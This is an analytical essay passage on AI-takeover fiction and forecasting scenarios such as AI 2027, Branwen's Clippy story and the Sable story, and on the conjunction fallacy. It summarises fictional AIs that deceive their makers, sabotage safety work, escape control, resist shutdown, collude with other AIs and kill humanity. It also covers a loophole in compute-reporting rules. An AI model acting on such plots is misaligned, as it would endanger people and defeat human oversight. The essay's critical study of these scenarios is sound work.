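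The repetition lets the ending show that a machine multiplying tiny probabilities by huge rewards never has a reason to stop. It works well as a dramatist's device, but an auditor with the logs would probably not have noticed that the two decisions matched.

After the missiles, the headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have nothing under them, and "The End?" follows. By leaving these sections blank, Branwen finally follows the rule that a record needs somebody to write it. The blanks could also mean that nothing a human would count as an event happens after the first month.

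Either way, this is probably the story's best use of documentary form, because the fixed series of headings makes the missing entries visible. But the same rule, applied strictly, would also have emptied most of the earlier headings, because nobody knew in the first hour that anything unusual had happened and hardly anyone understood it before Wednesday.

### The last word of *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* leaves no gaps in its account. By mid-2028, OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-5, is far more intelligent than any human, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In 2029, America and China agree to replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both countries to flourish.

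At the end of that year, an honest civil servant could have written an accurate report that mentioned cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, a peace agreement, a Dow Jones index above one million and no sign of treachery by any AI. Only the AIs in the story know that the agreement is "all a sham", a bargain that the two countries' AIs have made with each other, but the AI Futures Project can tell the reader.

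In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in their bunkers and submarines. The report describes this in two sentences, in a paragraph that also covers factories and solar panels, and continues in the same tone. By 2035, robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space to make rings of satellites around the sun. Robots also scan the brains of the dead, and according to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people died.

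The only readers of reports left in the story are bioengineered creatures on Earth, about as close to humans as corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving.

In the last sentence, the narrator says the civilisation that began on Earth has a glorious future, "but not with us". Until then, the narrator could have been a historian with access to every archive, but a historian who belonged to "us" would be dead, so a real report could never end with those words. The word "us" takes readers back to April 2025, when they and the writers could still do something about the outcome, and this gives the ending its point.

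Continuing the story past the extinction is partly for effect, but it also shows what the AI wanted the planet for, which the writers had to work out to explain why it would kill anyone. However, it requires a narrator outside the world of the report.

### Survivors without the evidence

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) leaves a few people alive. Clymer, who works on AI safety, presents the story as his worst nightmare, not a prediction. It begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their developer then uses a loop of self-improvement to produce U3, a far more powerful successor that soon automates the company's research. Some people are concerned that nobody can follow U3's internal reasoning, but commercial and international competition is too intense for anyone to slow down.

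U3 pretends to cooperate while it takes control of the company's computers, sabotages the safety work and spreads to rival countries and independent networks. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. Then it releases engineered diseases, including *mirror-life* pathogens, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Working from hidden industrial bases with the help of human collaborators, it outgrows what is left of the world's governments. In the end, it confines the few survivors to environments it manages.

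These survivors could write a realistic memoir of the war and of captivity, and they would know the outcome. But most of them would have poor evidence about the cause. The war started over fabricated intelligence, so an honest history by one of them might well blame the other side. The collaborators saw more, though presumably only what U3 let them see. Clymer's version includes U3's secret goals, so he needs a narrator with access that no survivor had.

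The survivors do help the ending. Extinction leaves nobody to experience the loss of control, whereas captives live with it every day.

### Sable inside a book of argument

Yudkowsky and Soares narrate the Sable story, the middle section of their book, as themselves rather than presenting it as a document, so they don't need to explain who survived to write it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the book as having three sections: the basic case for danger, a "sci-fi story" with caveats that it is only an example, and a discussion of what to do.

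SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, places the opening in the near future, when Galvanic finishes training Sable. The model has three new features. Two are on the list of changes that AI in Context made for its film: a more humanlike long-term memory, and performance that improves as the model runs on more machines in parallel. The third is that Sable reasons mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than in words, so a log of its thoughts would be of little use to an investigator.

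Galvanic sets Sable to work on its suite of mathematical problems. Sable has preferences nobody intended, and it escapes the company's control. A slow expansion follows, with waves of pandemics. By the last of the three chapters, Sable is a superintelligence and pushes its technology as far as physics allows.

The two writers vouch for that last chapter more firmly than for the rest. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". Specific technologies in it, such as artificial ribosomes, are speculative, but the writers find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, whatever machinery it used.

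So they are most confident about the part of the story that no human could have recorded. It matters less here than in the other three works whether the ending also needs a dramatic point, because a section on what to do follows it directly.

### Reasons that an investigator would have to infer

The AIs in these stories have undramatic motives, and none of them hates anyone. HQU tries to get a higher reward. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 serves an earlier model, Agent-4, whose goals are roughly to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve its own collective. Sable has "weird and unintended preferences", according to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writers avoid humanly recognisable motives better than they avoid other dramatic conventions, although Branwen has fun with this one, as when the second Clippy pities the first for its stupidity.

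But readers know these motives only because the narrators state them. Branwen writes in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* that a human examining HQU would have found it hard to say what it had grokked. The usual tools for looking inside a network produce something that looks like an explanation but leaves much of the network's activity unexplained. Branwen then tells readers that HQU had grokked the concept of being an agent in a world. He adds that HQU knows humans would call its plan cheating and doesn't care. An investigator might need years to establish either fact, or might never establish it.

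The AI Futures Project does the same thing in two footnotes. In an early one, it warns that nobody can look inside a large network and read off a list of its drives, so researchers have to do something like psychology, using experiments and scattered clues. In a much later one, it lists Agent-4's goals.

The scenario's other ending shows how people might find out. The safety researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim the work is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict each other because they can no longer coordinate their answers. The team also has a new lie detector, trained on lies that weaker models found in Agent-4's messages. Companies had ignored earlier detectors because they gave so many false alarms.

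From all this, the team concludes that Agent-4 was hiding discoveries so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. This passage is closer to a real investigation than anything in the race ending, but the team has uncovered only a plan and is still inferring the goals behind it.

*Turn Left to Eden*, a short story on the Effective Altruism Forum, does the opposite. Its narrators are dead and couldn't have written a report, but they know about as much about the machine's mind as its victims would. They speak as a "we" that fades out while alarms shriek in empty streets. They know that something was out there, some "arranger of matter", but not whether it was rejoicing or afraid.

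One of the main disagreements about AI takeover is whether training will give AI systems dangerous goals. A narrator who states an AI's goals as fact saves time but also settles that question within the story, and the reader may not notice.

### Stories in place of evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about the whole of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they say offers parables where they expected evidence. They aren't neutral, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and acknowledge that their critics think its work will destroy the world. By their account, nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. The chapter on why AI systems would develop alien goals has about 800 words of dialogue between two creatures watching Earth and over 1,400 words about Galvanic and an AI named Mink,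 but effectively no empirical research.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory behind the stories can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to be friendly and many goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say this about anyone. They give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everybody, which they consider implausible without specific evidence.

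The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from long experience with colleagues that poisoners are rare, whereas the proportion of highly capable AI systems with dangerous goals is in dispute. The critics' objection to the book's dragon analogy is more convincing. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to dragons that somebody tries to enslave, and argue that however slowly the dragons grow up, the adults will coordinate and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to handle. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky himself warned against using imagined events as precedents in this way.

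One commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and people dismiss experiments that do produce it as artificial. Another thought the alien goals were a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

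The first reply is right that an argument can be sound before there are data on its conclusion, but the argument still needs secure premises. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The Sable story's ending requires an answer to each. Alignment has to fail, the AI has to win, and nothing beforehand can have prepared anyone well enough to stop it. A reader who finds each scene believable may come to think these questions are settled.

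Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they included the story to illustrate how the future could go, in a way that ties together the abstract arguments of Part I, and that those arguments "are what ultimately carry the case". They don't claim that the story is evidence, so the complaint about missing evidence is mainly a complaint about Part I.

They also tell the story because some people find the danger "a lot more real" when vividly imagining one path to ruin. This is probably true, and it is also how good-story bias works. If the arguments in Part I are sound, the story helps readers take a real danger seriously, but it would be just as vivid if those arguments were wrong.

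They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, optimistic stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Writing one might well expose a hidden assumption, but it would produce another story whose details could be wrong rather than the evidence Barnett and colleagues asked for.

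## Why a story must choose one path

A hopeful story would share a weakness with the grim ones, because every detail is one more thing that could turn out differently. An analyst who doesn't know how an escaped AI would get money can write "by theft, fraud or honest work", but a narrator has to choose one. Branwen has Clippy exploit a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, so his story can come true only if such a currency exists, has the right flaw and still has money in it when Clippy arrives.

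Yudkowsky complained about this in 2007, in his essay on fictional evidence. Combined with a finding from psychology, the complaint becomes an argument that applies especially to documentary stories:

1. A narrative states particular events in order, so it is a *conjunction*, a claim that several things all happen.
2. A conjunction is never more probable than any one of its parts, so adding an event can only lower the probability of the whole, or at best leave it unchanged.
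3. Readers tend to find a story more probable when it gains details that fit.
4. So a writer who adds documentary detail may lower the story's real probability while raising the reader's estimate of it.

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A reader who instead gives each step a probability of 0.8 should give the whole story a probability of about 0.11, which is odds of about eight to one against.

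Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Once Clippy has stolen several hundred million dollars, it will almost certainly spend some of them on computing power, so that step barely lowers the story's probability. Anyone who forgets this and doubts each step afresh can make almost any future look impossible. It's also easy to cheat by splitting steps. If someone splits a step with a probability of 0.8 into two, the halves should be about 0.9 each, because they must still multiply to 0.8.

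### The forecasters in Istanbul

The evidence for the third step comes mainly from experiments that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. In the most famous one, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia read a description of a woman named Linda, who sounds much more like an active feminist than a bank teller. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the experimenters described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. The detail about feminism misled people because it fitted the picture they already had of Linda.

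In another problem, which is closer to a plot, the students read about John P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several possible findings of a police investigation by probability. For half of them, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The students gave the version with the motive a better average rank (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is most probable), even though the version without it includes killings for any reason. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is plausible but wouldn't have occurred to the reader unprompted, which is roughly the kind of motive a thriller writer looks for.

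They also tested forecasts for 1983, using students and then professionals. Each person saw only one version of a question:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students, April 1982 | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |
| 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, July 1982 | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
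| The same congress | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Most of the people in Istanbul were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Even so, their estimate for invasion plus suspension was more than three times their estimate for suspension alone.

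This result is a little less damning than it looks, because no forecaster in Istanbul gave both numbers, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who read about Poland may have found it a plausible cause of a diplomatic break and sensibly raised their estimate, while someone who read only about the break may never have thought of Poland. In that case, the people who said 0.14 percent were partly at fault for failing to imagine a route to a break. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller for oil because a big fall in consumption brings a price rise to mind anyway. The experiment can't settle which group was nearer the truth, and the absence of a break in 1983 doesn't help, since both groups thought one was very unlikely.

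That defence doesn't work for the Linda problem, where people compared the two statements directly. Even when the question was framed as an imaginary ten-dollar bet on one of them, 56 percent chose the answer that can't be right. But the experimenters designed their problems to bring out the error, and they warn that the results don't measure how common it is elsewhere.

The participants in these studies didn't read footnotes or click links, so applying the results to documentary form is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Tversky and Kahneman compare the scenario writer to an attorney who fills in unknown facts with guesses, which makes the case more coherent and less probable. They also quote a line from *The Mikado* about details that lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". A footnote giving the exact type of a defence contract would be good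 at adding that verisimilitude. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the same experiments, asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions.

Unlike a bare detail, a citation can raise the real probability of a step. Suppose a story depends on a single doubtful step with a probability of 0.8, and a linked paper justifies raising that to 0.9. If the writer then adds a second step at 0.8, perhaps because there is a good paper to link there too, the probability of the whole story falls to 0.72, but a reader who has seen two real papers probably trusts it more than before.

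### When one path is enough

Taken literally, the argument would also condemn accurate accounts of real events. In 2025, nobody would have given a noticeable probability to the prediction that about 1,200 AI agents would trade messages during a test and break into Hugging Face, and that one of them would call itself PHASEONE. Any true history is very improbable beforehand if it is detailed enough. Low probability therefore can't be a fault in itself, and whether it matters depends on what the reader wants from the story.

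Some readers only want to know whether a program in a data centre could threaten people at all, and one possible path is enough to answer them. In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, somebody suggested preventing this particular disaster by filling the internet with stories about friendly AI, so that a system like HQU would recognise itself in those instead. Davidmanheim replied that the story showed that nearly every objection people had raised to the idea of AI becoming unsafe fails, and that it was never meant to show that this failure was likely.

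Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, although they call it highly misleading to rely on scenarios mainly to judge probabilities. They mention a defence lawyer who tells a jury how somebody else might have killed the victim. The lawyer doesn't have to show that somebody else probably did it, because reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal.

In an argument about AI, though, the burden of proof is in dispute. Someone can grant that a takeover is possible and still put the odds at one in a million, and a single story gives them no reason to change that estimate. The path also has to be possible, not just easy to picture. If one necessary step can't work, a reader who couldn't see how a takeover could happen still has no explanation.

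### Many improbable paths to one outcome

An outcome can be likely even when every path to it is unlikely. Suppose an analyst sorts possible AI takeovers into 43 kinds by the first method that succeeds, so that each takeover belongs to only one kind. One kind has a probability of 3 percent, twelve have 2 percent each, and thirty have 0.5 percent each. The total probability of takeover is therefore 42 percent (3 + 24 + 15). If a novelist writes about the most probable kind, the novel still has a 97 percent chance of being wrong, even though takeover is nearly as likely as not.

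Now suppose the other 42 kinds add up to only 1 percent. Takeover then has a probability of 4 percent, and the novelist would write the same book. A reader who correctly judges the plot to be 3 percent likely still can't tell which of the two cases is true.

(If the routes don't exclude each other, adding them counts some futures twice. Two independent routes that each have a 30 percent chance of working give 51 percent between them.)

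This reply answers one bad objection to takeover stories, but it doesn't show that takeover is probable. There are also many kinds of future in which nothing terrible happens, and anyone can lengthen either list by dividing it more finely. The paths to takeover may also share a condition. If takeover requires AI systems with goals that people couldn't live with, and there is a 10 percent chance that such systems ever exist, then the total probability of all 43 kinds can't exceed 10 percent, however many routes the analyst adds. Estimating that chance requires general arguments about goals and oversight, because any figure used in a story is an assumption.

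Tversky and Kahneman add that people who think in scenarios tend to favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. If the plan is the machine's, takeover depends on many things going right, and readers will overlook the many silly ways it might fail. The same applies to a plan by people trying to keep control, except that the failure readers underrate is takeover.

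I don't think either description fits the whole of a story like Branwen's. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy reflects just after escaping that it has only one copy, so "any blow is fatal". At that point everything has to go right for the machine. By Sunday it is running on about a billion devices and can survive losing most of them, so from then on it is the people who need everything to go right. The danger in such a story depends a lot on how long the first period lasts, and Branwen gives it less than a week.

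### Details that can be exchanged

Branwen sometimes avoids choosing. He offers six possible reasons why HQU suddenly starts to do better than its rivals, each introduced by "perhaps", including a single useful line of code, a repaired fault in its memory, a malfunctioning processor that gives it too many resources, and plain luck in avoiding many small problems. He then moves on with "Whatever it is". He can leave the question open because nothing later in the plot depends on the answer. If each of the six had an independent 5 percent chance of giving a run such an advantage, at least one would do so in 26 percent of runs (1 − 0.95⁶).

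The theft on Friday is exchangeable in the same way. Branwen had to pick one method, which specialists disputed, but Clippy just needs several hundred million dollars from any source. Suppose there are ten independent ways to get the money, each with a 0.2 chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, the same as the chance that ten necessary steps at 0.8 all succeed. Clippy therefore gets its money about 89 percent of the time.

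In reality the alternatives wouldn't be independent. If banks and exchanges froze all large transfers for a week, several of the ten would fail together, so the true figure would be lower. Someone who says "it would have found another way" should ask whether the same obstacle could block all the other ways too.

A reader can allow for exchangeable details by reading a story at the right level of generality. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone who sees a shape moving in the dark. That person does well to call it a dog, because "beagle" is a rash guess and "animal" is too vague. In Branwen's story, "it exploits a rounding error in a cryptocurrency" is too specific and "it acquires resources" is too vague. "It steals a lot of money online within days" is about right, and a reader can then ask how probable that is.

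Some steps have no substitute at any level. HQU has to end up acting on a goal that people would never accept, and people have to fail to stop it while they still can. The story is only about a takeover if both happen.

### From computers to factories

It is harder to decide whether an AI's move into the physical world is one of the exchangeable details. In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader objected that Clippy would need factories and physical labour, and had always found this step the least believable part of hard takeoff. The reader asked how Clippy would build a swarm of self-copying machines, even if it could design them from public research.

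The story gives only half a sentence, on the second Friday, to Clippy manufacturing hardware to suit its needs, and the nanomachines appear soon afterwards. Branwen describes them with some care but doesn't explain who makes the first batch. He rules out a single virus-sized machine that could take any molecule apart as chemically and thermodynamically impossible, and instead describes an ecosystem of simpler machines, each running a network of about 10,000 parameters.

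In his reply about the engineered plagues, Branwen said he supposed he would have to add a whole section about how Clippy exploits the tens of thousands of genome-synthesis companies and other suppliers of biological products he expects to exist by then. The published story has no such section.

This is a good answer to half of the objection. Clippy wouldn't need its own factory if it could order from someone else's, and it could use a chemical supplier or a machine shop the same way. The plague is also easy to replace as a way to kill people, since Clippy could use hijacked drones or a nuclear war instead.

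Clippy has to defeat people and then keep its computers running without them, but the story treats these as one problem. A plague helps with the first and makes the second harder, because it kills everyone who repairs power stations and makes chips. PoignardAzur, who expected the rebuilding to take years, pointed out that Clippy's robots would themselves need power, maintenance and replacements from the supply chain they were trying to save, and that a badly timed solar storm could destroy Clippy. If each robot lasts three years, a workforce of 3,000 has to build 1,000 a year just to stay the same size, and building them also requires mines and chip plants.

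Other stories solve the second problem, but slowly. In *AI 2027*, the AIs cooperate with people for years, until there are enough robots to run an economy. Clymer's U3 builds hidden industrial bases with the help of human collaborators. Both rely on living humans to do the work until machines can take over. I can't think of a way to avoid this without assuming something like the nanomachines, and somebody would have to make those first.

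So the step can be replaced, but apparently only with a slower one. A commenter in the same thread thought that people who work with computers all day underestimate how hard it is to get things done in the physical world, but that this would probably delay a takeover by only months or years. Such a delay matters little to whether AI could ever take over, but it matters a great deal to a story with a heading that reads "1 Month". It also makes other steps less probable. An AI that needs people for another five years has to keep looking trustworthy all that time, while they can examine it, disagree about it and perhaps switch it off. The objection is therefore strong against the hard takeoff that Branwen set out to write, but fairly weak against takeover in general.

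Critics of takeover arguments often complain that nobody gives a concrete path. When someone gives one, other critics, and occasionally the same ones, reply that such a specific series of events is absurdly unlikely. No story can satisfy both demands, because each added detail makes a path less probable. The reader who asked about factories was much fairer, and followed the path Branwen offered to a point where it seemed to stop.

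### What writing the steps down exposes

The question about factories came up because Branwen had written a timetable. If he had only asserted that a superintelligence would find some way to act in the world, a critic could have doubted the claim but could not have pointed to a particular week in which the robots were missing.

Kokotajlo makes a similar case for concrete scenarios, that working one out can change the writer's mind about how likely something is. In his 2021 post, he complained that most serious discussion of the future was very abstract. *AI 2027* compares itself to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. Officers can learn from such a game that they would run out of a certain missile in the second week, even if they don't believe the war will follow the script.

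Choosing one path also helps people who disagree with it. Max Harms went through *AI 2027* period by period in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), part of a series in which writers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute speak only for themselves. He agrees fully with some entries and can say exactly where he departs from others. He considers September 2027 too early for Agent-4, partly because he expects obstacles that the scenario doesn't discuss. These include managerial bloat, in which combining the work of ever more AI workers uses ever more computing power, and a kind of contagious rebellion, in which groups of AIs talk each other out of their restrictions. Two people who compared only their overall probabilities of disaster would probably not have discussed these obstacles.

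Detailed stories are also useful for testing policies, even when the stories are improbable. In Branwen's story, companies have to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, a measure of the total computation used. The regulators set this limit after an earlier disaster that seems to have needed more than 75,000. HQU's run stays under the limit, but it relies on datasets and settings that took much more computation to produce, and the rule doesn't count that computation. Later Clippy finds a supercomputer whose memory is just small enough to escape the same rules. A regulator can learn from this that a limit on single runs misses the computation used to prepare for them, and that lesson holds even if other details of the story, such as a cryptocurrency with a rounding error, never recur. A regulator learns much less when a rule passes such a test than when it fails, since a rule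 that would have stopped Clippy might be useless against Sable.

Some evidence suggests that setting out the parts also protects readers from the error about Linda. In a survey problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the plain version, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. That share fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 percent when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes.

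A scenario report could try the same thing. A footnote to each major event might estimate how many of a hundred futures that had reached that point would include the event. If ten such estimates were all eighty, at least some readers would multiply them and find that the whole sequence happens in only about eleven futures in a hundred. Nobody knows whether this would work as well for AI as for heart attacks. But the footnotes would be a documentary detail meant to narrow the gap between how probable a story feels and how probable it is.

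### A future without surprises

Harms calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth", and he thinks its writers know it. In the real world, he writes, a government puts tariffs on AI chips, terrorists carry out a major attack, a superpower goes to war with its neighbour, or a crucial chief executive turns out to be a criminal. Something like this will almost certainly happen in the months ahead. Adding a few such events would make the scenario more realistically strange, but less realistic in another way, because those particular events probably won't happen.

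Suppose 50 surprises are possible during the period a story covers, each independent and each with a 3 percent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 percent, so a story without surprises has a 78 percent chance of being wrong. If the writer tries to fix this by adding only a blockade of Taiwan, the story becomes less likely. The chance that the blockade happens and the other 49 surprises don't is 0.03 × 0.97⁴⁹, or about 0.7 percent, so the story without surprises was 32 times as probable.

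An analyst can write "exactly one of these will happen", which has a probability of 34 percent and is more likely than no surprises. But a narrator can't write a scene in which an unspecified one of fifty things happens. Branwen's "perhaps" works for a cause that stays in the background, but it would be very odd for a war. The smooth story is the best single guess, but it will still mislead a reader who takes it as a picture of what the period will feel like.

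### Why the most likely date comes too early

Surprises also delay events more than they speed them up. Harms points out that a hardware breakthrough could bring the events of *AI 2027* forward, but not by as much as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay them. The scenario came out in April 2025, less than three years before the end of 2027, so surprises could bring its events forward by less than three years but could delay them indefinitely.

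This makes the distribution of possible dates lopsided, with a peak early on and a long tail. In a lopsided distribution, the *mode* (the single most likely date) and the *median* (the date by which there is an even chance that the event has happened) can be years apart. An invented example:

| Year in which AI passes some milestone | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
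| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 31%, spread over ten years | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, at 20 percent, and the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 percent. That makes 2027 the best choice for a story that has to be set in one year, but anyone planning a budget needs to account for the 80 percent of cases in which the milestone comes later.

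Harms gives similar figures for *AI 2027* itself. He thinks people lose control around the end of 2027 in the most probable single story, and around 2030 or 2031 in the median story. When he wrote, forecasts for the arrival of general AI on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold also peaked at about the end of 2027 and had a midpoint in 2031.

He blames part of the difference on repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Psychologists call the result the *planning fallacy*. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes three months with probability 0.7 and nine months with probability 0.3. A planner who assumes the most likely duration for each stage predicts 30 months, but the chance that all ten stages run on time is 0.7¹⁰, less than 3 percent. The most likely number of delays is three, for a total of 48 months.

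But the planner's smooth path is still the most probable one. A rival who names the three stages that will go wrong has about a 0.2 percent chance of being right, because there are 120 ways to choose three stages out of ten. The most probable path therefore leads to an improbable date, which in this example is the earliest possible and a year and a half before the most probable date.

Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and think it too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. In his piece for MIRI, he admits that he doesn't know how to avoid this. He only wishes that the scenario's warnings to readers were more prominent, since one of them is in its first footnote.

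## Branching endings and sets of scenarios

A more prominent warning would tell readers that other futures exist but wouldn't show them any. Some writers instead commit less firmly to a single future. The smallest change is to leave one step of the story open. Others add a second ending or a second story, and a few play the future out as a game instead of writing prose.

### Leaving one step open

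Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* lists several causes that "perhaps" helped HQU. A reader who doubts that a faulty processor helped can suppose instead that HQU stumbled on a clever design that people had tried thirty years earlier and abandoned too soon.

In a longer story, the possible causes would lead to different events. A useful line of code would work again in the next run, and other companies would presumably find it too, so there would soon be several systems like HQU. A processor fault might never happen again. Branwen can ignore the difference because his story ends within a month.

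A writer can therefore leave a step open with little extra work if the alternatives soon lead to the same events, but otherwise has to follow each one separately. The passage also offers alternatives only for *how* HQU improves, and none for a reader who doubts that it would improve at all.

### Two endings and one vote

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, has two endings that split in October 2027 and don't rejoin. A whistleblower has leaked the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other, so two members changing their votes would change the ending.

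| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Next model | Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4 | Safer-1, which is weaker but reasons in readable English |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| AIs make a secret deal | Two misaligned AIs, in 2029 | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one, in July 2028 |
| Enforcer of the deal | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
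| Outcome | Nearly everyone dies in 2030 | People survive, and a tiny circle controls the AIs |

Both endings share everything before the vote, including a single American leader, a Chinese rival two months behind and a model that is working against its makers. They also have much in common after it. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, so someone who expects AI to improve much more gradually will find neither branch plausible. Apart from the AI's name, both endings have the same passage about unemployment, in which AI manages the economy "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced".

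The vote also makes for good drama, because it depends on a warning that arrives in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they find it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. There would then be no memo, leak or vote, and so no point at which the story could branch. Events would presumably continue much as they do in the race ending, but without anyone having chosen it. Because both endings follow from a decision, readers may expect that people will face a similar decision in reality.

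The AI Futures Project chose the outcome of the slowdown ending in advance, which it had not done for the race ending. It looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to an outcome where humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation".

The slowdown ending describes how things could go well, given that they do, and leaves open how likely that is. Similarly, if a football team is three goals down with ten minutes left, scoring four quick goals may well be its most likely way to win, but it will still almost certainly lose. The page offers the endings side by side under "Choose Your Ending", though, which makes them look equally likely.

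Steering a story toward a chosen ending can also make its plot less plausible. Kokotajlo later admitted that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks it would probably have found some way to resist.

### Three companies and a model that fights back

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from that flaw and makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

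Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with China's leading model and eventually spreads its files across the internet. Over a dozen countries start using it. Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. Agent-4 and its ally had put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, so they offer a bargain to Elara-3, Elaris's aligned model. Elara-3 gets Earth and a quarter of space on behalf of America and its allies, and the other two AIs share the rest.

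The scenario's author, Steven, kept the dates of *AI 2027* because changing too much at once would "muddy the analysis". He thinks much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. Keeping the dates fixed is only a loose experimental control, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Steven says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. People fare far better in this scenario than in the race ending, but a reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from competition between companies rather than from Steven's optimism.

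Futures that are hard to work out, like dull ones, are less likely to become stories. Steven writes in a note that the bargain might hold or collapse into a world war, and that he can't easily tell which is likelier. For the story, he chose the version in which it holds, largely because it was "more tractable to model".

### A plan written as a story

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its next long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which has a different purpose. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a wish list and a road map.

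In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to hold it back until 2040. Companies must publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that can outdo top human experts, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Like *AI 2027*, the scenario features the superpowers, is narrated year by year and assumes that AI would race ahead if nobody intervened. It changes the date and, more importantly, the criterion for including events, which is that they seem desirable and feasible rather than likely.

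Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if that happened, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

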